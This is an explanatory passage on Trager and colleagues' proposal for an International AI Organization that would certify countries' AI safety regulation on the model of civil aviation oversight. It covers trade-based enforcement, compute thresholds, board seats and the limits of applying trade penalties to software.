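Trager and colleagues take civil aviation as their main model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It cannot ground them, but the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country fails to meet the agency's standards. China and the EU have related policies. A country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

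An International AI Organization would do the same for AI. It would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each has adequate safety rules and enforces them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so laboratories would not have to reveal their secrets to foreign inspectors.

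The rules might require licences for companies that train advanced models, for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips, and for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Limits like the last one go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in the year of the proposal, used about twenty times as many operations. Trager and colleagues say the threshold would need regular adjustment.

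Enforcement would be partly automatic. Governments often fail to punish violations because each would rather leave the burden to others. Under this plan, a country would have to write the trade limits into its own law before it could be certified. The penalties would then apply unless governments acted to remove them. Trager and colleagues cite a study finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

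Countries without leading developers would gain more from this design than from the other two. They could sell AI products in the certified markets and would have representatives on the organisation's board. A country with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would cost less than building its own agency and might be more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared inspections to those of a lift company, because people would have less confidence in a sign saying the building's owner had checked the lift.

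This is also the only one of the three designs with a ready penalty for a leading state, which would lose its certificate and its access to other members' markets. But the size of the penalty depends on how much of the world market the remaining members hold. If certified countries account for 80 percent of the world's AI market, staying outside is very costly. If a member with half of the world market then leaves, the others can deny it access to only 30 percent. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could start a chain of withdrawals.

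Other members might also hesitate to withdraw a leading AI country's certificate. Refusing flights from a country with poor safety inspections is inconvenient, but refusing American AI could shut down software that hospitals and banks use every day. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear ones. The seats would encourage these countries to join but also give them a say in judging their own conduct. The great powers share an interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these powers' interests in AI differ more.

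Trade limits are harder to apply to software than to aircraft. An airliner has a registration number and lands at a known airport, but a customs officer could not tell that a company had built a product on a renamed foreign AI model. The limits would work better on online services from well-known developers, which a regulator can identify and block.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start and let others join later. The EU already has the main tool, the power to restrict sales of models that break its rules. A first version of the arrangement could recognise other countries' AI regulators as equivalent, so that their companies would not be tested twice. American developers would then have a commercial reason to want a competent regulator at home, even if their government did not want to join.
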